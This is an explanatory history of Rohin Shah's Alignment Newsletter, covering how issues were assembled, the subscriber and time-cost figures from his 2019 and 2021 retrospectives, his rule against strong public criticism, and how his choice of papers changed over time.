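# The retrospectives and the end of Rohin Shah's Alignment Newsletter

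## How the newsletter began and how an issue was made

The Alignment Newsletter (AN) was a digest of new research on AI alignment, the work of making AI systems do what their developers or users intend. The computer scientist Rohin Shah founded it and wrote most of it. The first public issue went out on 9 April 2018 and the latest, AN #173, in July 2022. In a full entry, Shah summarised a paper or blog post and then gave his opinion of it. He published reviews of the whole project in April 2019 and April 2021.

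Shah started a PhD in 2014 on program synthesis, in which computers write programs from a description of what the program should do. According to his profile page at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research centre at UC Berkeley, he joined the centre in his fourth year, after he became convinced that building safe, aligned AI was important. His doctoral work concerned systems that learn to help a person without knowing at first what the person wants. In April 2018 he was about a year into the subject, and he later remarked that he had started the newsletter while still new to the field. He finished his PhD in 2020 and went on to DeepMind. By June 2026, when Rob Wiblin interviewed him for 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast, he was head of AGI alignment and safety there.

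The field was hard to follow because its work appeared in so many places. *The Alignment Newsletter #3* (2018) covered academic papers, a congressional subcommittee's hearing on AI and public policy, and forum posts by users named William_S and cousin_it. Shah explained in 2022 on TalkRL, a podcast about reinforcement learning, that a machine-learning paper takes months to publish and a blog post can take days, but that a reader who isn't an expert struggles to pick out the good posts. Even people inside the field had trouble keeping up. Rosie Campbell, who worked at CHAI, recommended Shah's digest in *Ai Newsletters* (2018), a blog post that opens with how hard it is to stay current in AI. These readers needed someone to find each week's work and tell them which parts were worth their time.

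### From a CHAI seminar to a public list

The idea for the newsletter came up at a CHAI seminar, where somebody suggested that members take turns searching for the week's new papers and emailing them to everyone else. Shah already did that search every week, so he offered to do the job alone. He was also summarising papers for his own notes, and sharing those summaries would take little extra work.

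Shah has given two slightly different accounts of what came next. On TalkRL he remembered sending only links at first, adding a sentence on each after a couple of weeks, and writing fuller summaries later. In his *Alignment Newsletter One Year Retrospective* (2019) he recalled planning from the beginning to give a quick summary and say who should read the paper. He also recalled realising by the fourth internal issue that he couldn't summarise everything he found, so he sent some links without summaries from then on. The 2019 account is probably more reliable, because Shah wrote it a year after the events and linked to the internal issues so readers could check.

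Colleagues told him the emails were useful and that he should make them public. He waited a little under two months, during which he kept changing the format inside CHAI. He reasoned that a launch draws on "people's willingness to try out new things", which he regarded as a common resource that a careless project uses up for everybody. He thought that if two or five alignment newsletters had already fizzled out, people would have expected the next one to fail and would not have subscribed. For the same reason, he promised himself to keep going for at least six months, as long as most other people found the newsletter valuable. A year later he still thought the promise had been right, though he couldn't name any good outcome from it.

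The first public issue had two recipients, Shah and one test reader. He then announced the newsletter online, describing it as a set of weekly emails that CHAI had found useful enough to share. A week later, AN #2 had 141 subscribers. He also added public versions of the five internal emails to the archive.

### Making an issue

Shah began each issue by looking for material in other newsletters, on blogs, on Twitter and on Arxiv Sanity, a website for sifting new preprints that was his main source of academic work. By the spring of 2019, Arxiv Sanity had more or less stopped working for him, for reasons he didn't know, and Twitter kept showing him controversy even though he carefully avoided clicking on it. He was asking his readers to suggest other sources.

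He put what he found into a spreadsheet. He had built a private version before the first public issue to replace a Google Doc where he tracked his reading. An item could have a summary, an opinion and a category, or be just a link.

In the first months, summaries were meant to help researchers decide whether to open a paper. Shah only later wrote some that were long enough to read in place of the paper. The summariser's opinion followed the summary, and by 2019 Shah considered opinions probably the key feature of the newsletter. He argued in the *One Year Retrospective* that many papers aim more to look impressive than to convey facts. He added that even honest papers come from people who already believe their idea matters, which biases the literature towards enthusiasm, so a researcher who wasn't involved can help others see how much the work matters. He worried that his own posts got no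 such outside opinion in the newsletter, and saw no easy fix. One of his few regrets about the launch was not studying Import AI, an established newsletter heavy on opinion, more closely beforehand. He might then have seen the value of opinions and detailed summaries at the start instead of a couple of months later.

The items were then sorted into categories such as "Reward learning" or "AI strategy and policy", which gave some structure to what Shah admitted was a "giant wall of text". A few went at the top of the issue as highlights, for people who would read nothing else.

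A script Shah had written then turned the spreadsheet into an email. He credited much of the newsletter's smooth running to not having used a specialised tool. With his own script, he could add whatever checks he liked. It threw an error if an item had an opinion but no summary, or if the summariser's name was unrecognised. A blank name meant Shah had written the summary. When Richard Ngo volunteered to write summaries in September 2018, Shah only had to add a "Summarizer" column and change a few lines of code. In *Alignment Newsletter #28* (2018), the lead entry, on a position paper about inputs designed to fool machine-learning models, is labelled "summarized by Dan H", for Dan Hendrycks, who joined soon after Ngo. Shah later invented a tag that found an earlier entry and linked to it automatically, and he was a bit embarrassed to have copied those links by hand for so long.

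Issues went to subscribers by email through the mailing service Mailchimp and also appeared on Twitter, the community blog LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, a related site for alignment research. Xiaohu Zhu translated issues into Mandarin, and Robert Miles recorded them as the *Alignment Newsletter Podcast*.

### A changelog of the spreadsheet

Shah asked readers to think of him as someone who maintains a giant spreadsheet of alignment papers and "incidentally also sends out a changelog" (a list of what has changed since the last version), rather than as someone who summarised a bunch of papers every week. Given how the script worked, this was almost literally true. The spreadsheet held everything the newsletter had sent out, plus a few other papers.

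It also suggested that someone doing a literature review on, say, learning a reward function from human behaviour could go to that category, read the summaries, and choose which papers to read in full. Someone who came across an unfamiliar paper could search for its title and read the summary and opinion first. Shah expected most of his summaries to be more useful for this than the paper's own abstract. Searching by concept was most useful for ideas found in blog posts, since Google Scholar handles academic ones well enough. He urged readers to try it with "Prosaic AI alignment", the project of aligning AI systems built by roughly the methods already in use.

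Shah consulted the spreadsheet a couple of times a week, often to find out what he had once thought of a paper. But he said he was unusually well placed to benefit from it, because the categories made intuitive sense to him and he read far more than the typical researcher. The spreadsheet had no material from before 2018. It was also weak on agent foundations, the mathematical study of what an ideal reasoning agent would be like, because Shah often found that work hard to understand and left good examples out. A newcomer who relied on it to review agent foundations would have written a thin review, and might not have noticed.

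### An early issue: AN #3

AN #3, dated 23 April 2018, shows the format two weeks after launch. It covered 21 items, counting each once. Eleven had summaries, and nine of those also had opinions. Another nine were only links, and the last was a pointer to Import AI. Ten of the 21 were listed under "AI capabilities" and concerned general progress in AI, with no direct bearing on alignment.

The first highlight was a paper by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and a co-author, *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*. Shah's one-paragraph summary follows the paper's argument in order. When one person hires another, the two have different incentives. In theory, a contract that specified the best behaviour in every possible situation would solve the problem, but nobody can write one, so people use incomplete contracts. Designers of AI systems likewise can't write down everything they want, and misalignment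 comes from the gap between the reward function they write and the one they would have wanted. People cope with incomplete contracts because they share a common-sense understanding of what society will and won't sanction. The paper's main conclusion is that AI systems will have to learn that understanding too.

The entry ends with two sentences under the label "My opinion". Shah was excited to see such a strong connection to an existing field of research, and he especially liked the section on building in common sense. The paper's title appears again further down, in the category for research agendas, with a note that the summary is in the highlights.

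The second highlight was William_S's post on iterated distillation and amplification, Paul Christiano's proposal for building a capable AI system out of many small, overseen steps of reasoning. Shah used the opinion section to tell people to read the post, which he called excellent, and said his summary had definitely not captured all the important ideas. In another opinion, he wrote that he was somewhat surprised that a paper's method for learning extra "intrinsic" rewards for reinforcement learning worked, since it seemed to use no information that wasn't there already. He asked anyone with an explanation to get in touch.

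### The rule against strong criticism

That last opinion is about as critical of a technical paper as the newsletter got in its third week. From the beginning, Shah deliberately avoided strong critiques of any particular piece of research, and he explained why in the *One Year Retrospective*.

The main one was that he expected to be wrong. When he had a negative impression of a paper or research agenda, he thought there was about a 90% chance that talking to the authors would improve his opinion of it. He thought this was true of other readers too. Authors know more about why their approach might work than they manage to write down, so a summariser who relies only on the text will tend to be too harsh. The 90% is an estimate from experience, not a count of conversations, and an opinion can improve and still be low. Even so, it is a good reason not to publish first reactions in a newsletter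 that a whole field reads.

He had two further reasons. First, the newsletter probably shaped the views of a large share of the people thinking about AI safety, which risked information cascades, where people adopt a belief because others hold it. He wanted to summarize views he disagreed with fairly, not attack what would inevitably be a strawman of them. Second, he didn't want to alienate people, whether or not his criticism was accurate.

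Milder disagreement was allowed, as in AN #3's entry on an essay by the machine-learning researcher Michael Jordan, who argued that excitement about human-like AI was distracting people from more useful systems. Shah agreed that the media overhyped both the technology and its risks. But he objected to Jordan's claim that human-imitative AI would not be sufficient for building things like self-driving cars, asking why an AI with human intelligence couldn't do whatever human engineers would do. He offered one possible answer for Jordan, that nobody might know how to give the system all the data people have, and said he wished Jordan had discussed the question more in the essay.

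Shah admitted two drawbacks to leaving out part of what he believed. It made him more likely to say something false by accident or to give a wrong impression, which he accepted as a real problem. It also kept some disagreement out of the newsletter, and disagreement is one of the main ways a field makes intellectual progress. This troubled him less, because the progress didn't have to happen in a newsletter. He took most of his stronger objections to the Alignment Forum, to emails and conversations, and to a private edition for CHAI. The same script produced both editions, but Shah removed the strong critiques from the public one.

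The arrangement is a little at odds with his reason for including opinions. He valued them as a counterweight to authors who are too positive about their own work, and the rule made the published ones less critical. CHAI researchers could see what he really thought of a weak paper, but outside subscribers could not tell whether a lukewarm opinion was his full view or only the part he could publish.

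He suspected that the rule also lost him readers, because an argument is more fun to read than a dry summary, but he wasn't sure that was bad. One reader commented on the retrospective that the policy made sense for a newsletter, but that he felt less urgency to write in with corrections because the newsletter had no strong negative opinions.

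## Was it worth the time? The one-year retrospective of 2019

After a year of writing the newsletter, Shah wanted to know whether it was worth his time. CHAI's *Rohin Shah Publishes One Year Retrospective on the Alignment Newsletter* (2019), a three-sentence notice, describes his review as an estimate of how valuable the newsletter had been. Shah was more modest in the *Alignment Newsletter One Year Retrospective*, where he introduced the section on impact by saying he would "try and fail" to work out whether the benefits exceeded the costs. He had decent figures for his audience and his own hours, but very little information about what researchers got out of the issues they opened.

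### Who was reading

On 5 April 2019 the newsletter had 889 subscribers. Just over half of them typically opened an issue, and 10–15% clicked on a link in it. That means about 450 people opened each issue and roughly 90 to 130 followed a link. An unknown number of others read it on LessWrong, the Alignment Forum or Twitter. Shah thought the open and click rates were very high for a mailing list. He added that the comparison might make them look better than they were, because online shops have an incentive to send lots of emails even if few people open them.

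Of the 889 subscribers, 520 joined in just seven weeks, each of which brought in more than 25 people. The launch announcement brought in 139 people in the first of those weeks and probably most of the 90 who joined two weeks later. The next biggest jump, 112 people, followed a tweet on 23 July 2018 in which Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, listed his favourite newsletters. A post on the blog Slate Star Codex and LessWrong's decision to feature AN #13 helped to bring in 66 more over the next two weeks, and Rosie Campbell's blog post in October brought in 36. Shah couldn't explain a jump of 77 in the summer, though he thought he had known the cause at the time. The other weeks averaged about eight new subscribers.

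Shah had done no publicity himself since the announcement, and he wasn't sure he should. The newsletter assumed readers already knew the basic arguments about AI safety, and someone who came across it through a tweet probably didn't. But a few readers had told him it was reasonably easy to follow.

As the list grew, the share of subscribers who opened issues fell, though the number who opened them rose. Shah's main guess was that the keenest people had signed up first. Readers might also have been getting bored without unsubscribing. The open rate had been stable for several months, which counted against boredom, unless keener new subscribers who came by word of mouth were offsetting the bored ones. He could have checked the data on individual subscribers, but admitted that he didn't care enough to.

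He cared more about who these people were. He reckoned that even if most technical safety researchers and most strategy and policy researchers had subscribed, they would make up only 100–200 of the 889. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that the field had about 400 full-time equivalents in 2022, so 100–200 three years earlier is plausible. Shah guessed that the rest were people with an intellectual interest in AI safety, technical researchers concerned with things like fairness and bias, and non-technical researchers who wanted a sense of what AI could do.

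To find out more, he drew 25 subscribers at random and looked them up. He had met eight of them and had heard of two more. His rough categories were:

| Category | People |
|---|---|
| Researchers with no publicly obvious interest in existential risk | 6 |
| Could not be found easily | 5 |
| Existential-risk community | 4 |
| Students | 3 |
| People interested in AI and existential risk | 3 |
| AI researchers sympathetic to concerns about existential risk | 2 |
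| People involved with AI startups | 2 |

Existential risk here means the risk of human extinction or a comparable, permanent disaster. If the four community members and the two sympathetic AI researchers represent the people Shah was writing for, they make up 24% of the sample, or about 210 subscribers on the full list, which is close to the top of his estimate. But with only 25 names in the sample, the true share could easily be anywhere from 9% to 45%, or 80 to 400 people. Also, not everyone in the existential-risk community does research. Shah's main takeaway was that he found it very hard to see why anyone he didn't already know had subscribed.

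A commenter tried to explain the number of subscribers using the yearly survey of effective altruists, people who try to do as much good as they can with their money and careers. About 2,500 people answer it. The commenter assumed that they were between 10% and 70% of the movement, and settled on an estimate of about 10,000 effective altruists. About 16% of respondents called AI risk a top priority, which gives roughly 2,000 people after generous rounding. If half of those were considering a career in the field, that would be about 1,000 people, close to the number of subscribers.

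Shah found this "roughly plausible", but from his own experience he would have guessed that 100–200 people were trying to enter the field. He wrote that there might be a large group he never met, or that he and the commenter might mean different things by a career in the field. His doubt was reasonable. Even if the guess that half were considering a career is right, the commenter's own range for the size of the movement gives anything from about 300 to 2,000 people, so the match with 889 could well be luck.

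### What the newsletter was supposed to do

Shah listed five ways in which the newsletter might be valuable:

1. Technical researchers would learn more about parts of the field outside their own.
2. Newcomers could build up their knowledge without a mentor.
3. The field's reputation would improve, especially among other AI researchers.
4. Shah and CHAI would earn a reputation that gave people good reason to listen to them.
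5. Subscribers outside long-term AI safety and strategy would get something from it too.

He had started the newsletter for the first of these, and it was still his main aim. He had expected any help to newcomers to be small, but was now less sure of that. The gains in reputation had surprised him, because he hadn't expected so many readers. He thought an issue that mixed careful writing about current AI with speculation about the future would show other AI researchers that he wasn't "some random outsider" criticising them. He was fairly confident that the effect on reputation was positive. He had become best known for the newsletter, and that August he told potential writers in his *Call for contributors to the Alignment Newsletter* (2019) that it had certainly built career capital for him.

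Shah counted the value to subscribers outside the field as zero, except for newcomers, because he knew too little to estimate it. This was a severe assumption, since by his own estimate at least 689 of the 889 subscribers were not researchers in the field. He was surprised that they read the newsletter at all, because it relied on jargon and intuitions that he didn't explain. He considered four explanations: the newsletter was easier than he thought, people used it only to find links, it gave them an illusion of understanding, or they enjoyed feeling part of an elite that could follow the jargon. Only the first seemed plausible to him, but a second-year college student commented that the last "might be me at this point".

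Shah therefore needed to know whether technical researchers were learning about each other's work, but they rarely told him. Not counting comments from one person at CHAI whom he often talked to, he received a comment on the newsletter's content about once every three or four weeks. Few people think of replying to a mass email, but the issues also drew few comments on the sites with comment sections where they appeared.

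Shah considered several explanations for the silence. Readers might treat the newsletter as a list of links, which would give them little to discuss, though he was fairly confident that many valued the summaries and opinions. Or they might find nothing to correct. That would suggest he was accurate, but if he was only telling people what they already believed, he wasn't accomplishing much. He thought he was most likely telling readers things they hadn't known but immediately agreed with. This didn't reassure him much, because he shared the LessWrong writer Raemon's intuition that people who agree so easily aren't learning much.

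One regular commenter had a more mundane explanation. Writing a comment on LessWrong hardly seemed worth the effort, because email subscribers would never see it and the people who did might not care about the particular paper. He suggested giving each important paper its own discussion page on the Alignment Forum. Shah thought this was worth trying, although he expected very few other people to use it. Another reader proposed a monthly feedback week, and Shah liked the idea of asking for feedback at set times.

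The lack of feedback also made it hard for Shah to judge the newsletter's mistakes and benefits. He knew of very few mistakes he had made, mainly, he thought, because nobody had told him about them. He still thought that most of the expected value came from researchers following more areas, but he considered it entirely possible that this wasn't happening at all and that the newsletter was good only for reputations.

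### Fifteen hours an issue

Shah's time was easier to count, at about 15 hours per issue. Over 52 weeks that makes 780 hours, in line with his own total of 700–800. He would have done some of this reading and summarising anyway, so he separately counted the "extra hours" he spent only because the newsletter existed. There were 4–5 of these a week at the beginning and 8–10 by the spring of 2019. If they rose steadily, they add up to 312–390 over the year, which agrees with his figure of 300–400.

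The extra hours doubled even though Shah still spent 15 hours on each issue. The summaries had become more detailed, but Richard Ngo and Dan Hendrycks now contributed 2–5 hours between them, which roughly made up for the added work. As a newcomer, Shah had wanted to read a lot of papers for his own benefit, and the newsletter was partly a by-product. A year later he wanted to read less, so more of the 15 hours was work for other people.

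Shah said the newsletter's 300–400 hours were about as much time as he had spent on two of his research projects combined, including the resulting papers, blog posts and talks. One project was on inferring what people want from the state of the world around them, and the other was on learning people's biases. When he was short of time, he let the newsletter slip. He had fallen more than a week behind in the month or two before the retrospective, but he didn't count this as a real mistake because he wanted to be free to work on whatever was most pressing.

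A rough calculation, not Shah's own, illustrates how much the newsletter had to achieve. Suppose that only the 100–200 researchers count, and that an hour of their time is worth the same as an hour of his. His 8–10 extra hours per issue then equal 2.4 to 6 minutes per researcher. To justify that time, an issue had to save researchers that much on average, or teach them something worth that much, after subtracting the time they spent reading it. Even at the upper end, a net saving of one hour for one researcher in ten would be enough.

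That is a low bar, but two things could raise it. If only half of the researchers opened an issue, the same share as for the list as a whole, each of those readers would have to gain 5 to 12 minutes. Shah would also otherwise have spent the time on his own research. If an hour of that was worth ten hours of another researcher's time, the original 2.4 to 6 minutes would become 24 to 60, which is a large benefit for a weekly email.

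Time saved is also the wrong measure for much of what Shah wanted. A researcher who reads a summary from a distant subfield usually wasn't going to read the paper, so the summary saves no time. It is useful only if the researcher does something better because of it, perhaps months later, and Shah had no way of seeing that.

### Could the newsletter do harm?

Shah thought information cascades were the only potential harm from the newsletter important enough to discuss. He believed that nearly everyone in the field read it, so a mistaken belief of his could spread through the whole field, with researchers growing more confident in it because their colleagues held it too.

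He wasn't too worried. The newsletter contained so much that he doubted any single idea would spread widely through it, since some readers would forget it. The exception might be a big idea that he repeated often. His best example was his general opposition to the approach to AI safety associated with the philosopher Nick Bostrom and with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, but that approach still seemed common among researchers after a year of the newsletter. He also thought established researchers were unlikely to adopt a whole paradigm only because their colleagues had, though they might give their colleagues' views too much weight.

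The example is weaker than it looks because one year is a short time for researchers to change their minds, and nobody knows how common the approach would have been without the newsletter. The example also concerns a dispute that most researchers already knew about, whereas a cascade is more likely on questions where they have no view of their own.

A commenter argued that the format protected readers. Because the opinion was separate from the summary and often differed from the views in the paper, readers could see that there was something to disagree about. The commenter also said that this community was unusually alert to cascades, and that two contributors writing different opinions on the same paper would probably stop one.

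Shah replied that journalists are also separate from the people they report on, yet readers still agree with them uncritically. He conceded that those readers are mostly not experts. But he feared uncritical agreement from researchers working in other areas, so he thought the analogy partly held. He accepted the point about the community's alertness and called it his main reason for not worrying more, but he wasn't confident that it was enough.

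Shah had the stronger argument. The commenter's case relied on readers seeing disagreement, but Shah kept his strongest criticisms out of the public edition. The researchers he worried about misleading were also the ones he most wanted to help, because the newsletter's main benefit and main danger both depended on readers trusting his account of work they didn't know well. Both would be small if those researchers were learning very little from it.

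### Thanks as evidence

Shah concluded that the newsletter would not be worth his time if it only improved reputations, even without counting the hours that Ngo and Hendrycks put in. He still judged it worthwhile because so many people in the field had thanked him that he thought it must be giving them something, although he couldn't say exactly what. His best guess was that it provided a lot of value, but he saw a "non-negligible chance" that he would change his mind if he understood what each reader was getting.

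Thanks are weak evidence for this. People who get nothing from a newsletter seldom write to say so, and a reader can be grateful for an email that has no effect on their research. Weak evidence might still be enough if the newsletter only had to be worth a few minutes to each researcher, but not if Shah's own research was worth several times as much per hour. He doesn't try to settle in the retrospective whether it was.

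The comments under the retrospective were warm, but most came from people outside the audience Shah was trying to reach. One reader did describe the benefit he was aiming for, saying that without the newsletter they wouldn't know how to find all the relevant new work. Four others called themselves laypeople, outsiders or students. One, a layman who helped with infrastructure for technical people, read it now and then to follow the overall trends. Another, not yet seriously involved in AI research, skimmed it on LessWrong with the idea of going back through the archive in a few years. A third found only some entries useful, usually those that drew on ideas from subjects they knew better. The fourth, a college student, looked up whatever was unfamiliar and was gradually building a base of knowledge. Shah had once expected this kind of benefit to newcomers to be small.

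Shah warned against reading too much into the few comments from skimmers. He expected skimmers to far outnumber careful readers, so these comments were weak evidence about whether careful readers existed. He was right, and so he also couldn't use the comments to settle his main question.

He had hoped a three-minute survey would tell him more, and he urged readers to fill it in, preferably after reading the retrospective. One respondent, the layman, copied an answer into the comments. Shah does not seem to have published the rest. That August, in the call for contributors, he told applicants without qualification that the work was impactful and referred them to the retrospective for the reasons, though the retrospective had been much less confident. In his *Alignment Newsletter Three Year Retrospective* of April 2021, he wrote that in 2019 he had been pretty uncertain about the newsletter's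 impact, that this hadn't changed, and that he still endorsed what he had written then.

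## More writers, then fewer papers: 2019 to the three-year retrospective

In the April 2019 *Alignment Newsletter One Year Retrospective*, Shah predicted that the amount of writing he wanted to cover would keep growing and that he wouldn't be able to keep up. It had already grown a lot in a year, especially since the launch of the Alignment Forum. Richard Ngo and Dan Hendrycks had taken on some of the summaries, but he doubted this could go on for long, because coordinating several writers and maintaining quality also took work.

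He considered a few ways to cover more. He could pay summarisers, which might attract people with more time and so keep the team small. He could let anyone send in a summary of something they had read and write only the opinions himself, since fixing a summary might be easier than writing one. He could also write training guides so that each new summariser took less of his time.

But he preferred to summarise a smaller share of the work. The newsletter was already so long that people probably didn't read all of it. Summarising everything would mainly have made the spreadsheet more complete, which he didn't think was worth the trouble. He would still add links to papers he hadn't read. He said he might change his mind if he better understood how the newsletter helped technical researchers, which he had just tried and failed to work out.

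A commenter on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, saw significant value in an open, exhaustive database of safety research and wondered whether a lab such as DeepMind or OpenAI was already building one in-house. Shah was 95% confident that nobody was. He agreed that the database would be valuable but suspected that a full-time researcher like him should do more research instead of "writing summaries of everything".

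A commenter on the forum also proposed setting up a small organisation to publish the newsletter, funded by a grant or subscriptions. The commenter argued that readers would then have less reason to worry that they were getting a lab's spin, and that editing the newsletter might soon be a full-time job. Shah thought an organisation had a high fixed cost and not much benefit. If he did the job full-time, he replied, the newsletter would roughly double in length and people wouldn't read most of it. The commenter pointed out that a growing literature also takes longer to sift. Shah answered that sifting took about five minutes an item, and that reading and summarising took most of the time.

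He assumes in his reply that a full-time editor would write more entries, but an editor could also write better ones or find out what readers did with them. Over the next two years, Shah first tried adding writers, then moved somewhat toward better entries with fewer, fuller summaries.

### Six recruits

By August 2019 issues were coming out only every two weeks, and Shah had a backlog of more than 100 articles that he would probably have wanted to send out. He published his call for contributors on 21 August, explaining that more work was appearing and that he had been giving the newsletter less time. He was more optimistic about his other work, and he no longer found reading papers as useful as he had at the start.

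He also hoped that more writers would bring a wider range of opinions. He had developed what he called "idiosyncratic beliefs", and thought he had become worse at reading a post from its author's point of view. He wrote that he would do worse than before at an Ideological Turing Test, in which someone tries to state a position so well that its supporters take them for one of their own.

The programme was an experiment, and Shah put the chance that it would become long-term at about 80%. Contributors had to seem likely to write at least 20 summaries, including four in the first month. Experts in topics the newsletter seldom covered, such as formal verification (proving mathematically that a program does what it should), only had to seem likely to cover relevant papers for six months. Applicants filled in a form and wrote a sample summary and opinion, which he expected to take one to four hours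 in total. He thought he could get a grant to pay people, but wasn't sure that the time they saved him would outweigh the paperwork.

He also wanted a publisher, who would turn the finished entries into an issue, have it proofread and update the database. This work took him only about half an hour per issue, but he hoped the publisher would also work on design and publicity. So many people were interested that he soon added a note saying he would be shocked if none of them worked out.

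On 28 September, CHAI's *Rohin Shah Professionalizes the Alignment Newsletter* (2019) announced that the newsletter had eight active summarisers, that everyone helping could choose to be paid, and that Georg Arndt had taken over as publisher. The eight were Ngo, Hendrycks and six new contributors Shah had taken on. By 2021 Arndt, of the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, shared the publishing and organising with Sawyer Bernath of the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, which gives free services to university research groups. A redesign in March 2020 made the issues look much less like a wall of text.

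The newsletter did become weekly again. In the roughly 85 weeks between AN #62, which linked to the call for contributors, and AN #145 on 9 April 2021, Shah and his contributors put out 83 issues. When Shah looked back in April 2021, he was puzzled to be at AN #145, because three years of weekly issues should have brought him to #157. He had forgotten about the fortnightly summer. Only nine issues came out in the 18 weeks or so from AN #53, dated 18 April 2019, to AN #62, instead of the 18 that a weekly schedule would have produced, which accounts for most of the missing twelve.

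By April 2021, nine people besides Shah could in theory contribute, but more than half of them no longer wrote summaries and the others wrote only occasionally, so Shah was still writing most of the content. He nevertheless thought that recruiting writers had "worked out great". The newsletter was weekly again, he was spending less time on it, and training people had been even easier than he expected. Most of the new writers had also produced a fair number of good summaries before they became less active.

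Shah had expected that keeping the programme going would mean finding new people every so often. He asked readers to see the lapse as a decision "not to continue the program despite its success", made because he had moved towards a different style of newsletter. He was still happy to take on anyone who would commit to about 20 summaries.

Shah's verdict is fair on schedule and hours, although the recruits were only part of the reason the newsletter kept its pace. It kept that pace even as they stopped writing, probably because he was also covering fewer papers. The programme did much less to widen the range of opinions, which was his other aim. In August 2019 he had given his idiosyncratic views as a reason to bring in other people, but by 2021 he thought it was fine to write most of the content himself, partly because the newsletter had become one about his own views.

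### From advertisements to explanations

Shah divided his summaries roughly into two kinds. An "advertisement" states the problem and the results without really explaining how they were reached, and mainly helps a reader decide whether to open the paper. An "explanation" also gives the key insights behind the results, with examples and definitions of the jargon, so that a reader can learn them without opening the paper. Over the years he had moved towards explanations. The average summary had probably become longer, but each issue had fewer of them, so he thought issues were about as long as before.

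Shah devoted a whole issue to explaining each of a few topics. In AN #127 he explained Cartesian frames, researcher Scott Garrabrant's mathematical way of describing agents. Garrabrant studies the different ways of dividing the world into an agent and its environment, a division people usually take for granted. A frame consists of a set of options for the agent, a set of options for the environment, a set of possible worlds, and a rule that determines which world results from each pair of options.

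Shah's first example treated the Earth's atmosphere as an agent that can "choose" whether to trap sunlight, while in the environment the ice sheets either melt or don't. The world is Hot if sunlight is trapped and the ice melts, Neutral if only one of these happens, and Cool if neither does. An agent can *ensure* a property if one of its options guarantees it whatever the environment does, so the atmosphere can ensure that the world is at least Neutral by trapping sunlight. An agent can *prevent* a property if one of its options rules it out, so the atmosphere can prevent a Hot world by not trapping sunlight. An agent *controls* a property if it can both ensure and prevent it. The atmosphere controls nothing, because either of its options can lead to a Neutral world. Shah told readers that he had picked such an unnatural example so that they would think about the rule instead of relying on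 their intuitions about agents.

Garrabrant's original posts use a lot of category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics. Shah left it out and explained what the operations mean. He also skipped one definition because he found it too unintuitive. He hadn't read most of the proofs, but he could reconstruct convincing arguments for many of the theorems, and he counted this in the theory's favour. Readers who would never have worked through the mathematics could learn the main ideas from the issue. The issue also slightly improved the spreadsheet's weak coverage of this kind of theory.

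It's hard to tell how much readers wanted issues like this. In Shah's *Alignment Newsletter* (2018), an index of the issues on LessWrong, AN #127 has 53 points from readers' votes, compared with 24 for the issue before it and 16 for the one after, but it has no comments. Shah ran another reader survey in April 2021 and got 66 responses, at least one of them a duplicate. On a scale from 1 ("Useless") to 5 ("This is amazing!"), full-issue summaries averaged 3.88, the lowest score for any part of the newsletter. Ordinary summaries averaged 4.27, the highest. Opinions, which he had called the key feature two years earlier, averaged 3.95.

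The low score surprised Shah, because readers had told him unprompted that they especially liked the long summaries. He planned to write probably fewer of them. He would still do one for something like "bio anchors", a method of forecasting when AI will transform the world, but might write something shorter on more specialised theory. This was a sensible adjustment to a small difference, since even the least popular part scored close to 4, which meant "Keep doing this" on his scale.

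### Fewer papers, chosen by fit

Two years after worrying that there would be too much to summarise, Shah was writing longer summaries even though the field had grown, because he had become more selective. He had stronger opinions about what alignment researchers needed to know, and he chose articles partly by how much they agreed with his own understanding of alignment. He wrote that other researchers would probably have picked quite a different set, especially of academic papers. He admitted that the newsletter was no longer as good an overview of the field, though he thought it was still pretty good.

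This mattered to readers. In the 2021 survey, by far the most common answer about the newsletter's value was that it helped them keep up with the field, especially with articles that weren't on the Alignment Forum. Those were often academic papers, and Shah thought his choices about which papers to include were his most personal. One or two respondents asked him to list the papers he had no time to summarise. He had done this at the start, but stopped because nobody seemed to click on the links.

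Shah attributed the change mostly to his views having settled. In 2018 he probably still found everything confusing, and his views seemed to change wildly every couple of months. They stabilised soon after the first retrospective, when he had been working in AI safety for about a year and a half. By 2021 he felt he had a relatively firm framework and was investigating details within it. He pointed to a conversation from August 2019 that he still felt pretty good about, although he might now frame some points differently and could probably argue them better. If he had had a similar conversation in August 2018, he doubted that he would still have endorsed it a year later.

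The conversation was an interview on 6 August 2019 with AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI. The group published the transcript as *Conversation with Rohin Shah*. Shah mainly argued that AI would probably not cause human extinction by working against people, even without extra effort from longtermists, who give great weight to the far future. He put the chance of avoiding this at about 90%, an estimate he called extremely rough and made without accounting for other researchers' opinions.

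His main reason was that AI would probably develop gradually. Systems would then fail in smaller ways before they could fail catastrophically, and researchers would fix the underlying problems. He also expected more capable systems to become easier to understand, because they would use concepts like the ones people use. Finally, he doubted the assumption behind many arguments for AI risk that a system consists of a goal and a separate general intelligence that pursues it. He thought trained systems were more like collections of rules of thumb that had tended to earn reward.

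In AN #80, about five months after the interview, he summarised it together with three others and said he still broadly agreed with what he had said. He would now put more weight on the warning signs researchers would see and on gaps in the arguments for disaster. His optimism depended heavily on gradual progress. He put the chance of doom at 70% if AI advanced in a sudden jump, though with far more uncertainty. AN #80 has 95 comments in the LessWrong index, far more than any other issue, and nearly half of the issues have none. Much later, the introduction to 80,000 Hours' podcast interview *Rohin Shah on DeepMind* still placed him "somewhere in the middle" between people who expect disaster and people who dismiss the risk.

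Shah's account suggests that his views settled because he had worked out most of what mattered, but he was also choosing papers partly for agreement, so he may have been meeting fewer ideas that could change his mind. Only 15 days after the AI Impacts interview, he admitted in his call for contributors that he was getting worse at seeing things as other authors did. His choices also affected other safety researchers, many of whom might never hear of a paper he left out. In 2019 a commenter had called the newsletter "a pretty prominent clearinghouse" for academic alignment research, and Shah agreed that it strongly amplified work among safety researchers.

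He therefore warned readers in 2021 not to treat the newsletter as an evaluation of people's work. Even readers who deferred to him completely would be wrong to use it that way, because he often misjudged how important a paper was by his own standards. He also chose papers by how much other researchers would benefit from knowing about them, not by how good the work was for the world. Progress on a known problem, such as learning from human feedback, could be very important and still not be worth telling everyone about. He suggested that busy readers use only the highlights or the spreadsheet.

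A couple of survey respondents asked Shah to clarify how he chose articles, and about a month later he set out his editorial policy in AN #149. He described it as his current practice and didn't commit to it. To get a summary, an article generally had to contain a new idea and decent evidence that the idea was true, useful or worth considering. He also looked for some way it might help an alignment researcher. For a highlight, he asked whether most technical alignment researchers would find the article useful to read.

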